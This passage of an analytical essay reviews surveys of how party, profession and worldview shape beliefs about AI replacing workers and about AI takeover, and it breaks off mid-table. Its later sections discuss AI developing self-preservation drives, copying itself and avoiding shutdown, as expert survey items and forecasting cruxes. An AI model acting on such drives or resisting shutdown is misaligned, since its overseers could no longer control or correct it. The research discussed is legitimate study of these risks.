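Suppose two groups are the same size. In the first, 80 percent expect AI to replace workers and 80 percent expect it to lower wages. In the second, 20 percent expect each. If the two answers are unrelated within each group, as the method usually assumes, 64 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second will give both answers. Someone who gives both therefore has a 94 percent chance of belonging to the first group. Someone who expects replacement without lower wages is equally likely to belong to either group.

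*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes four groups of survey respondents: Complementers, who think AI will enhance people's abilities; Substituters, who think it will replace their labor; Skeptics; and Uncertains. It is unclear whether the Skeptics expect AI to have little effect or have no firm expectation, because Magistro describes them as doubting AI's promised effects, while Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes them as lacking decisive views.

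Substituters were more likely to favor immigration restrictions, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. Complementers leaned toward retraining and wage insurance, which covers part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Borwein and colleagues conclude that these beliefs already divide voters along party lines. This is good evidence that politics and expectations of replacement are correlated. But the Substituters' policies come from both sides, since immigration limits usually appeal to the right and automation taxes to the left.

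The survey also can't show whether politics shapes expectations or expectations shape politics. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for the second in Western Europe. Workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and prospects from it, and people who expect to gain have less reason to support redistribution. On this account, expecting AI to augment their work can move people to the right.

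### Job loss and the parties' change of sides

Democrats now worry more than Republicans about AI and jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans feared AI job losses in their own households (Gadget Review; Daily Caller News Foundation). Axios (2026) reports a smaller gap on careers and wages. The parties barely differed when the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked about risks to society, and Pew Research Center found them equally concerned about AI in daily life in 2025.

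| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, from Gadget Review | Worried that AI will replace jobs in their household | 61% | 47% |
| Axios | AI will harm their career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |

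Democrats and Republicans seem to differ in their expectations of AI mainly when they think about their own work, although the polls vary too much in wording to be sure. This may be because Democrats have jobs that AI can do more easily. *The Politics of AI*, which uses Gallup data on American workers, shows that Democrats work in occupations more exposed to AI. In early 2026, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work, but this gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for education.

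A rough calculation suggests that occupation explains only a little of the gap in worry. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India. About 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI would probably replace their own job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. At those rates, if the share of white-collar workers were 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, occupation would account for about 2 points of the 14-point gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Dividing occupations more finely might explain more.

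Party loyalty may explain some of the rest, because the parties have recently switched positions on AI. In 2021 the psychologists Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward found that conservatives trusted AI less and were more averse to adopting it (cited in Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, 2025). Pew's surveys that year also found Republicans more concerned about AI than Democrats. By 2025, the share of Democrats more concerned than excited had risen from 31 percent to 51 percent, while the Republican share had fallen 9 points since 2023.

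An experiment from the same 2023 survey of Americans and Canadians was conducted before the change among Democrats. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked people to weigh job losses against lower prices when a company used AI or moved work abroad. People preferred AI to offshoring, and this preference was especially strong among Democrats.

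*Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks opinion continuously, finds that Republicans' average support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. It suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party controls the government. Axios reports that by May 2026, 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats.

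The link between party and expectations of AI reversed between 2021 and 2025, which should not have happened if party measured a stable theory of agency. There was no matching shift in political philosophy, such as conservatives abandoning Burke's view of human limits or Democrats adopting Marxism. The reversal looks more like the shift among the Republican economists whose growth forecasts rose when their party held the White House. Some of it could have other causes, since AI systems and each party's voters also changed a lot over those years.

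### What people think work is for

A better test would measure beliefs about labor directly, and Jacobs came fairly close. The survey measured how much workers valued pay and benefits, purpose and learning, belonging, and recognition, then sorted them by whichever they rated highest. Of the 6,224 people it could classify, 33 percent worked mainly for the work's own sake, 26 percent for pay, 23 percent for community and 17 percent for status. Party preference had virtually no association with these types.

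The types did differ in what they expected from AI. People who worked mainly for pay were the most pessimistic about its effects on society, while those who valued community or status were more worried about their own jobs. Hawley and John Paul II both thought that losing work means losing more than income, which might lead us to expect the most pessimism from people who find purpose in work instead. Workers who cared mainly about pay were most common in the United States and Britain, where people were more pessimistic about society than about themselves. This difference between countries could have produced the result by itself, but Jacobs reports that the main patterns also hold within each of the three Western countries.

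The percentages overstate how clearly the workers divide into groups. About 2,000 of the classified workers gave their top score to two or three values, and a tie-breaking rule assigned them to whichever of those values was rarest. The questions are also about a person's own job rather than labor in general. A Marxist who packs boxes might well say she does it for the money, while believing that work ought to develop people's abilities.

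### Expecting harm and wanting rules

Party is more clearly connected to what people want governments to do about AI. Local officials in the United States answered a survey in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. They expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, but also to benefit innovation and infrastructure. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently than Republicans did, though by 2023 most Republicans supported it too.

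These policy answers are poor evidence about forecasts, because two officials can expect the same amount of misinformation and still disagree about whether a government should police it.

Even political differences over AI policy are hard to find among the public. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Left-right ideology did not predict whether people wanted AI regulated, but seeing AI as a high risk did. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports an Annenberg survey in which two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little about AI, with similar shares among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

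The seven-country survey found no difference between people on the left and right in their support for AI regulation. Ideology could still affect that support indirectly by changing how risky people think AI is, but a strong indirect effect should make the left and right differ, unless another effect of ideology cancelled it out.

People's position in society may matter more than their politics or religion. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often saw technology as complementing workers, while the constituents were more likely to see it as replacing them. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the main differences in the groups' makeup. Politicians were more skeptical of technology's economic benefits where their communities had been highly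 exposed to earlier automation. Those politicians may have learned from what happened to their neighbors.

### Fear of losing control

Polls on AI takeover are scarcer than polls on jobs. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that 33.9 percent of Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligent AI to emerge. The Argument reports that a quarter of American voters think AI could cause human extinction, but only 6 percent name AI as one of their top two issues.

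These answers are hard to compare with forecasts. Someone who gives extinction a 1 percent chance and someone who gives it a 60 percent chance can both say that it "could" happen. Two parties could therefore give identical answers even if their members assigned extinction very different probabilities. Asking people for a probability and a date would reveal more about ideology than another poll about concern.

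General outlook seems to predict worry better than party does. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) sorted people in Latin America by their circumstances, economic views and trust in institutions, without using their answers about AI. The group it calls "Disillusioned Pessimists" was consistently the most afraid that AI would take jobs. A person who distrusts the government and expects the economy to get worse has reasons to expect a bad outcome from almost any new technology.

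Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, found that Americans who were more concerned about AI also thought speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards were worse in their communities. They divided 5,255 people into four groups by their views of AI's risks, and the most frightened group made up 29 percent. They explain the link between the two concerns with the cultural theory of risk, which Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky proposed in 1982. The theory holds that people fear the dangers that their worldview makes important, so their fears in different areas should go together. But anxious people, or people who tend to choose the strongest answer on any questionnaire, would produce the same pattern.

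Palm and colleagues describe an attitude closer to a theory of agency, called techno-skepticism. They measured it with statements such as that new technologies are more about making profits than improving people's lives, and found that it strongly predicted how much people supported using AI. Part of this result is almost true by definition, since someone who dislikes new technology in general will probably dislike AI. The statement about profits is more interesting, because a socialist and a populist conservative could both agree with it, even though a question about party would separate them.

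The public also knows less about AI than the people who build it. GeekWire cites a Pew survey in which most AI researchers expected AI to help the country over the next two decades, compared with fewer than one in five members of the public. Knowledge could explain part of that difference, but so could the researchers' careers and financial interests. A link between ideology and expectations found among the public might be weaker or stronger among experts.

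### Religion and conscious machines

Studies of religion give mixed results. Palm and colleagues review one study that found strongly religious students in Poland were more prone to fear AI than other students, and another that found thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations. Both findings can be true, since a person might accept a film recommendation from a machine and still fear what machines will become. The Polish finding doesn't fit the idea that belief in providence might make people calmer about AI, but students in one mostly Catholic country are weak evidence about evangelicals or Buddhists.

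AI could also influence religious belief. Data from 68 countries suggest that exposure to robots and AI may weaken religion, perhaps because automation gives people abilities that once seemed superhuman. If so, people who have worked closely with AI would be less likely to be religious, and survey researchers could mistake the effects of that experience for the effects of faith.

Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 philosophical questions for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Of those who answered the question about other minds, 39 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. Theism was among the best predictors of philosophers' other answers, so it might also explain much of their disagreement about machines.

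Theism can't explain most of the philosophers' reluctance to accept conscious AI, because only about 19 percent of them accepted or leaned toward theism. Even if all of those theists had rejected conscious AI, the 39 percent of philosophers who accepted it would make up only about 48 percent of the non-theists.

People's views about the mind don't determine whether they think AI could be conscious either. About 52 percent of the philosophers leaned toward physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 32 percent leaned against it. A physicalist can think that consciousness needs a living brain. Chalmers rejects physicalism but thinks future AI systems could be conscious, because he expects consciousness to depend on how a system is organized rather than what it is made of. The philosophers answered in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and fewer than a quarter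 of those invited completed the survey.

In the 2023 wave of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the nonprofit Sentience Institute runs, one in five US adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years. Unlike most answers in these surveys, this forecast has a date, but nobody will be able to check it in 2028 without an accepted test for sentience.

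Even a reliable test for consciousness wouldn't show whether AI will become autonomous, since a system wouldn't need feelings to take control. So a theist who is certain that machines will never be conscious can make the same takeover forecast as an atheist who expects them to be conscious by the end of the decade.

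## Why do experts disagree about replacement and augmentation?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected numerical forecasts of the American economy from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or study AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted finished it, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

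Each forecaster gave the odds of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. With rapid progress, it outperforms people at most mental and physical work, and can write a prize-worthy novel while other copies of it run the publishing company. The scenarios cover only what AI can do for no more than a human professional is paid, so firms could still be slow to use it.

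Forecasters then predicted economic growth and labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They did this once for the future they actually expected and again on the assumption of each scenario. These are the average odds of rapid progress and the median forecasts for mid-century:

| Group | Odds of rapid progress | Growth, as expected | Growth, if rapid | Participation, as expected | Participation, if rapid |
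|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists and AI experts together forecast that rapid AI progress would bring economic growth of about 4 percent a year and cut labor force participation from 62 percent today to 55 percent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI. Participation would fall anyway as the population ages, and economists expect it to reach 59.2 percent even if AI progress is slow. The remaining 4.2 points of the 7-point fall equal about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million. This estimate assumes that slow AI progress would not affect participation and that the scenarios differ only in AI progress.

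Labor force participation can fall without AI replacing workers. One economist wrote that AI could make people so rich that they prefer leisure, while others expected workers to stop looking for jobs because their skills had become obsolete. Either could cause the same fall in participation.

The economists' other forecasts for rapid progress are also mixed. By 2050, they expect labor's share of output to fall from 55 to 45 percent, but the median household's income to rise from about $81,000 to $100,000 after inflation, with unemployment at only 6 percent. A rough calculation from their medians suggests that workers as a group would earn about 13 percent more under rapid progress than in the future the economists actually expect, despite their smaller share, because the economy would be much larger. Restrepo similarly finds that total wages need not fall even as labor's share does.

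### Different AI or different effects?

Two economists may disagree about jobs in 2050 because they expect AI to develop differently, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues measured how much each kind of disagreement matters.

They began with each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, and fitted a curve to them to represent everything that person thought might happen. They did this for the future the economist expected and for rapid progress, and used the economist's odds of rapid progress to work out what he or she must expect otherwise. Then they pooled the curves and divided their total variance into four parts. For participation, the parts are:

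| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about outcomes within a scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Economists disagree almost entirely about how AI would affect labor force participation, and hardly at all about how capable AI will be.

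The economists' forecasts of participation in 2050 differ more because of the effects they expect from rapid progress than because of the odds they give it. A quarter of them put those odds at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter put them at 20 percent or more. But the median economist expects participation to be only about 3 points lower with rapid progress than without it, so raising the odds from 6.7 to 20 percent lowers the overall forecast by just 0.4 points. When the economists assume rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts spans 10 points, from 50 to 60 percent.

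The table makes the contrast look larger than it is, because variance squares the distances between forecasts. In 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for about 200 times as much variance as disagreement about the scenario, but it spreads the forecasts only about 14 times as far apart.

The 2050 figures have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave 20 years for it to improve. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every case, and another thought its state in 2030 would have very little bearing on its state in 2050. Two people who agree about 2030 can therefore disagree about how capable AI will be in 2050, and the method counts this as disagreement about AI's effects. The 2030 figures mostly avoid this problem and still support the same conclusion, though they cover a period in which most economists expect little to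 change.

The study's design may also have made the forecasters' odds more alike. Before giving their own odds, they saw that an earlier panel had averaged 30, 48 and 22 percent for slow, moderate and rapid progress. The economists then gave moderate progress 47 percent on average. But forecasters also saw charts of past growth and participation, which could have made their economic forecasts more alike too.

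Cunningham had earlier concluded the opposite, that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics. Both conclusions could be right about different people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out those who expect the fastest progress. Their "rapid" option also has no upper limit, so someone who expects machines to be able to do everything and someone who expects them to do most things would both choose it.

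Given this result, theories of labor could explain much of the disagreement, because they bear on whether new jobs will appear, what people will still want from other people, and how governments will respond. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' reasons reflect "priors about economics and institutions" more than the scenario they were assuming. But economists can also get such priors from their training or from studying earlier technologies, so this finding doesn't show that ideology causes the disagreement.

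### The reasons forecasters give

Forecasters explained their numbers in writing, and the researchers used language models to find common themes. The researchers also published some explanations in full, choosing them partly for the quality of the argument. The published explanations show which premises people use, but not how common each one is.

Economists most often attributed modest growth to slow adoption. One wrote that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. Narayanan also uses electric factories to argue that adoption is slow. Pompougnac, writing as a Marxist, expects slow automation too, because human labor is cheap, so the expectation isn't distinctively liberal.

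Many forecasters thought AI would replace workers at first but that new jobs would later make up for the losses, especially if progress was slow or moderate. This later job creation is the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model. Some people may expect it because they trust markets to find uses for labor, and others because earlier machines didn't cause lasting unemployment.

Some forecasts also reflect demand for human contact. With rapid progress, economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46 to 57 percent of the labor force by 2050, while industrial and skilled trade jobs shrink from 13 to 8 percent. The public instead expects care and service jobs to shrink to 42 percent. Like the economists, Milanovic, starting from Marx's formula for profit, expects a large sector of work that people prefer other people to do. One superforecaster compared future human artists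 to organic food, which some customers will choose even if the alternative is as good. That forecaster also expected humans to keep working as politicians and judges, and estimated that all such work would employ about 10 percent of adults, with perhaps another 15 percent in jobs that don't quite exist yet.

One economist argued that the distribution of wealth depends mostly on choices about taxes and education, not on technological progress. This is very close to Mill's view that distribution depends on human institutions. Another economist thought no American government could survive unemployment above 15 to 20 percent, so it would have to separate income from work before unemployment got that high.

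A third economist, explaining a forecast of greater inequality, wrote that more capable AI "weakens labor's outside option", meaning that workers would have less to fall back on if they refused a job offer. The phrase comes from standard bargaining theory, and nothing in the explanation shows that the economist is a Marxist, though the idea resembles Marx's "reserve army" of unemployed workers, whose competition for jobs holds down wages. Another economist expected inequality to hold back growth by reducing demand, but that doesn't show that the economist is a Marxist either, since Keynesians make the same argument.

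Forecasters who expect the most growth give little support to Andreessen's forecast that productivity will raise wages and demand without limit. Among economists who thought rapid AI progress would bring growth of at least 5 percent a year by 2030, the median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6 percent, compared with 58 percent among the others. Among superforecasters, the figures were 30 and 59 percent. The high-growth groups included only 15 economists and 10 superforecasters, who may have imagined more powerful AI than the rest did. But they evidently expect growth to come from machines that do the work without people.

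### Economists, computer scientists and industry staff

A second project makes it easier to compare professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, introduced monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and the public. In February 2026, its members answered a shorter version of the questions about growth and jobs. Compared with the economists in the original survey, LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the median odds, 20 percent instead of 10, but their median forecast of participation in 2050 under rapid progress was the same 55 percent. LEAP's median forecasts were:

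| Group in LEAP | Odds of rapid progress | Growth by 2050, if rapid | Participation in 2050, if rapid | Middle half of participation forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 4.0% | 55.0% | 47–60% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 23% | 6.0% | 52.0% | 44–60% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.5% | 50.0% | 30–57% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.4% | 55.8% | 50–60% |

Computer scientists thought rapid progress was less likely than economists did, but expected it to take more people out of work. This fits the finding that someone who expects more capable AI doesn't always expect it to have larger effects. The computer scientists also disagreed with each other far more than their median differed from the economists', so a forecaster's profession is a weak predictor of the forecast.

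The odds in LEAP need careful interpretation. In an earlier wave, members estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, reported their answers as the probability of each scenario. These are different quantities, since someone who expects 23 percent of the panel to choose rapid progress may be almost certain that most will choose something else. *Introducing LEAP* contained the error until readers pointed it out and the institute corrected it.

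Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in LEAP's tenth wave, on the possible benefits of AI, members expected rapid progress to add about 10 years to life expectancy. The title's contrast also appears in the earlier survey, where economists expected rapid progress to raise incomes but leave average life satisfaction at 6.5 out of 10, slightly below today's 6.7. John Paul II and Hawley would expect this result if people had money but no work. The forecasts don't show that economists had the same reason, though one wondered whether the economy could create jobs that people value for more than the pay.

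### Training, employers and money

Training could explain some of the differences between professions. Economists learn to compare a new technology with older ones such as electricity. Computer scientists study what systems can do and may think less about the firms that have to adopt them. But superforecasters don't share a background in either field, and their median forecast for participation under rapid progress is within two points of the economists' in both surveys.

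Experience and location may matter as much as profession. The economists in the first survey were younger and more European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to the answers of experienced and North American economists. This lowered the median for participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58 to 55 percent, and the median for growth from 4 to 3.5 percent. The change in participation is larger than the gap between economists and AI experts on that question, but with so few economists, a few heavily weighted answers could have caused both changes.

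Financial interest is harder to test because it could push forecasts either way. An AI company can attract investors by promising to replace expensive workers, or reassure customers and politicians by promising to assist them. Altman and Huang have publicly offered reassurance. In the first survey, AI experts forecast more growth under rapid progress than economists did, which might help the industry. But they also forecast 8 percent unemployment and a lower income for the median household, which would not help it. Neither kind of forecast is evidence of bias unless someone predicts in advance which one a forecaster with a financial interest will make.

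The AI expert group is also a poor test of whether self-interest shapes forecasts, since nearly half its members work at think tanks and similar organizations. Where Karger and colleagues report on industry staff separately, the staff don't seem to be promoting AI. They mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists did when explaining their productivity forecasts. Even if industry staff did expect more from AI than others, they might have held that view before they joined. Surveying people before and after they change jobs, and asking whether they own shares in AI companies, would help separate these explanations.

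### What the surveys can't show about politics

Karger and colleagues did not ask respondents about party, ideology or religion, and they grouped LEAP's members by profession when comparing results. Their most political questions were about support for six policies. Fifty-seven percent of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of economists, although the two groups' median forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 differed by less than two percentage points.

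Researchers could use the same data to check whether economists who support a job guarantee expect fewer people to be working. A link would be hard to interpret, because expecting job losses might lead an economist to support the guarantee. Donation and voter records, which Kay and colleagues used to find the politics of Wall Street Journal forecasters, would avoid that problem. But only about 24 of the 69 economists are from North America, probably too few to detect anything but a very large difference between the parties.

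## Why do experts disagree about AI takeover?

Experts' estimates of catastrophe from AI differ far more than their forecasts of its effect on jobs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts it below 1 percent. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, such as an irreversible collapse of civilization. It isn't quite the same as an AI takeover, since AI could take control and leave people alive, and a terrorist could use an obedient AI to kill everyone. Researchers have mostly asked experts about catastrophe or about control in general, so their answers are indirect evidence about takeover.

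### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and about 10 percent answered. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading conference. Most of the safety researchers among the 111 respondents came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the project.

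To write the questions, Field used a language model to extract objections to AI risk from 42 interviews with AI researchers, then turned the most common into nine statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The table gives the share who agreed and the average rating in each profession:

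| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
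| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Field found two clusters of answers. People who expected AI to be a tool without goals also tended to think that we could turn it off and that others overstate the risks. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

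These are tendencies, and the respondents didn't divide neatly into two camps. At least a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned (77 percent) and that people overstate the risks (43 percent). The professions differed more about control than about goals. Safety researchers were 1.6 points less confident than academics that we can turn off a misbehaving AI, but only 0.4 points more inclined to expect AI to have a drive for self-preservation. This comparison is shaky, because the safety researchers' nine averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven answered.

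Many respondents hardly knew the ideas behind the warnings. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, and 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The less familiar they were with it, the more they thought that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was only 0.23, or about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Only 15 percent of those who knew that term well thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

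Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between skepticism and unfamiliarity fits that explanation, but it would also appear if people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, or if a fellowship both recruits worried people and teaches them the vocabulary. Learning the vocabulary also might not change skeptics' minds, just as learning astrological terms probably wouldn't persuade someone who doubts astrology.

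The tool view raises the same problem. One person may conclude that AI is safe because they believe it will have no goals. Another may first dismiss the warnings as science fiction, then agree with any statement that counts against them. Preferences could matter too. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8. Wanting a technology can make it look easy to control, but people also have good reason to want a technology they already believe they can control.

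Field also ran a small experiment, which can separate cause from effect. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts: three warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed after any of them. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading a short excerpt is also a poor substitute for knowing a subject.

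### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave skeptics much more to read in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, and the journal Risk Analysis published the results in 2025. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts on the subject. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

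The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts, and arguing online and on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

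Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so unfamiliarity with those arguments doesn't explain why these skeptics stayed skeptical. It might explain the views of some of Field's respondents, who were mostly AI researchers and hadn't spent 80 hours on the question. The institute chose participants for their disagreement, so the size of the gap between the groups isn't typical. In its larger tournament the year before, the final median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

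The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their forecasts. Of the roughly 40 they considered, the one that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics gave this about a 1 percent chance and said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. The concerned group would worry less without one. On average, participants' answers implied that learning the result would narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by about 1.2 points, or 5 percent.

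Several such events together might change more minds, and people may be poor at predicting what would persuade them. But the weak cruxes included AI's near-term effects on the economy and progress in many of its abilities, so a forecaster could be right about jobs in 2030 and learn little about who is right about catastrophe.

The concerned group said it would change its estimate most if its peers, researchers who work on aligning AI, changed theirs. The skeptics said the same about their own peers, other superforecasters. Each group cared much less about what the other's peers would think. Deferring to people with a good record is sensible, but whom a forecaster trusts can then determine the forecast before any discussion of AI.

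### The years 2045 and 2450

The two groups largely agreed about the technology. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group an 88 percent chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

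The skeptics therefore expect people to remain in charge for centuries alongside machines that are better than them at almost every intellectual task. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to take over, and that many less common tasks would still require people. The institute doesn't think these arguments fully explain the 405 years. Part of the explanation may be that "outperform" covers both a machine slightly better than an expert and one as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

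The groups again nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned group estimated a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the skeptics estimated 30 percent. The skeptics spread that risk across the whole millennium, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

The two groups also disagreed about whether people could hold back from deploying powerful AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the project's researchers, reports that the skeptics gave a 20 percent chance, and the concerned group 4 percent, that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because they coordinated to stop it or because it cost too much. Of all the institute's questions, this one comes closest to measuring beliefs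 about human agency, though it mixes human choice with cost.

The institute traces the disagreement partly to different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, who helped drive large mammals extinct on most continents. Each group chose a different reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar. Assuming slow change would have been a poor guide to what happened to the mammals. The comparison with the mammals is also imperfect, because people design and test AI systems and decide whether to run them, and the mammals had no such control over humans.

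The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which skeptics distrust because small doubts about each step compound. But in their own summary, the concerned participants said that survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. One reader of the results suggested that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to argue at greater length, whatever kind of reasoning they prefer. Another pointed out that trusting long arguments in general would be a worldview, but trusting them only about AI might be special pleading.

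These starting points are not obviously political. Expecting slow change is consistent with Burke's conservatism, but a superforecaster can reach the same expectation by counting how often the world has changed quickly. The skeptics also have more faith in coordination. In Sowell's terms, confidence that people can agree to restrain themselves belongs to the unconstrained vision, but a conservative might share it out of respect for institutions that have survived worse. The story of the less intelligent species has no obvious political side either. A Thomist would deny that a computer belongs to any species, but could still accept the argument because it depends only on the computer's abilities.

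The institute's summary doesn't include the participants' politics. It does note that the skeptics met deadlines more reliably and may have been more conscientious, and that some early reviewers guessed the concerned group was more open to new experience. Psychologists have found that openness is somewhat correlated with liberal politics, and conscientiousness with conservative politics. But these observations are not a sound basis for inferring how anyone votes, because the two groups were recruited by different methods, which could also explain the contrast between them.

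Karger wants to ask both sides how close the world came to nuclear disaster during the Cold War. Their answers would be a good test of whether they disagree about AI in particular or about how fragile the world is.

### Can a belief about causes be political?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released from 2018 to 2026, using language models to break each guest's reasoning about AI into premises. Two models worked separately, and a third determined the final result. The study sorted the premises into current or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions.

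They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for conflicting premises. A conflict counts as a root if it would remain after the others were resolved. The table compares how common each type of premise was with how often it was a root of disagreement. Definitions make up the rest.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: roots | Jobs: premises | Jobs: roots |
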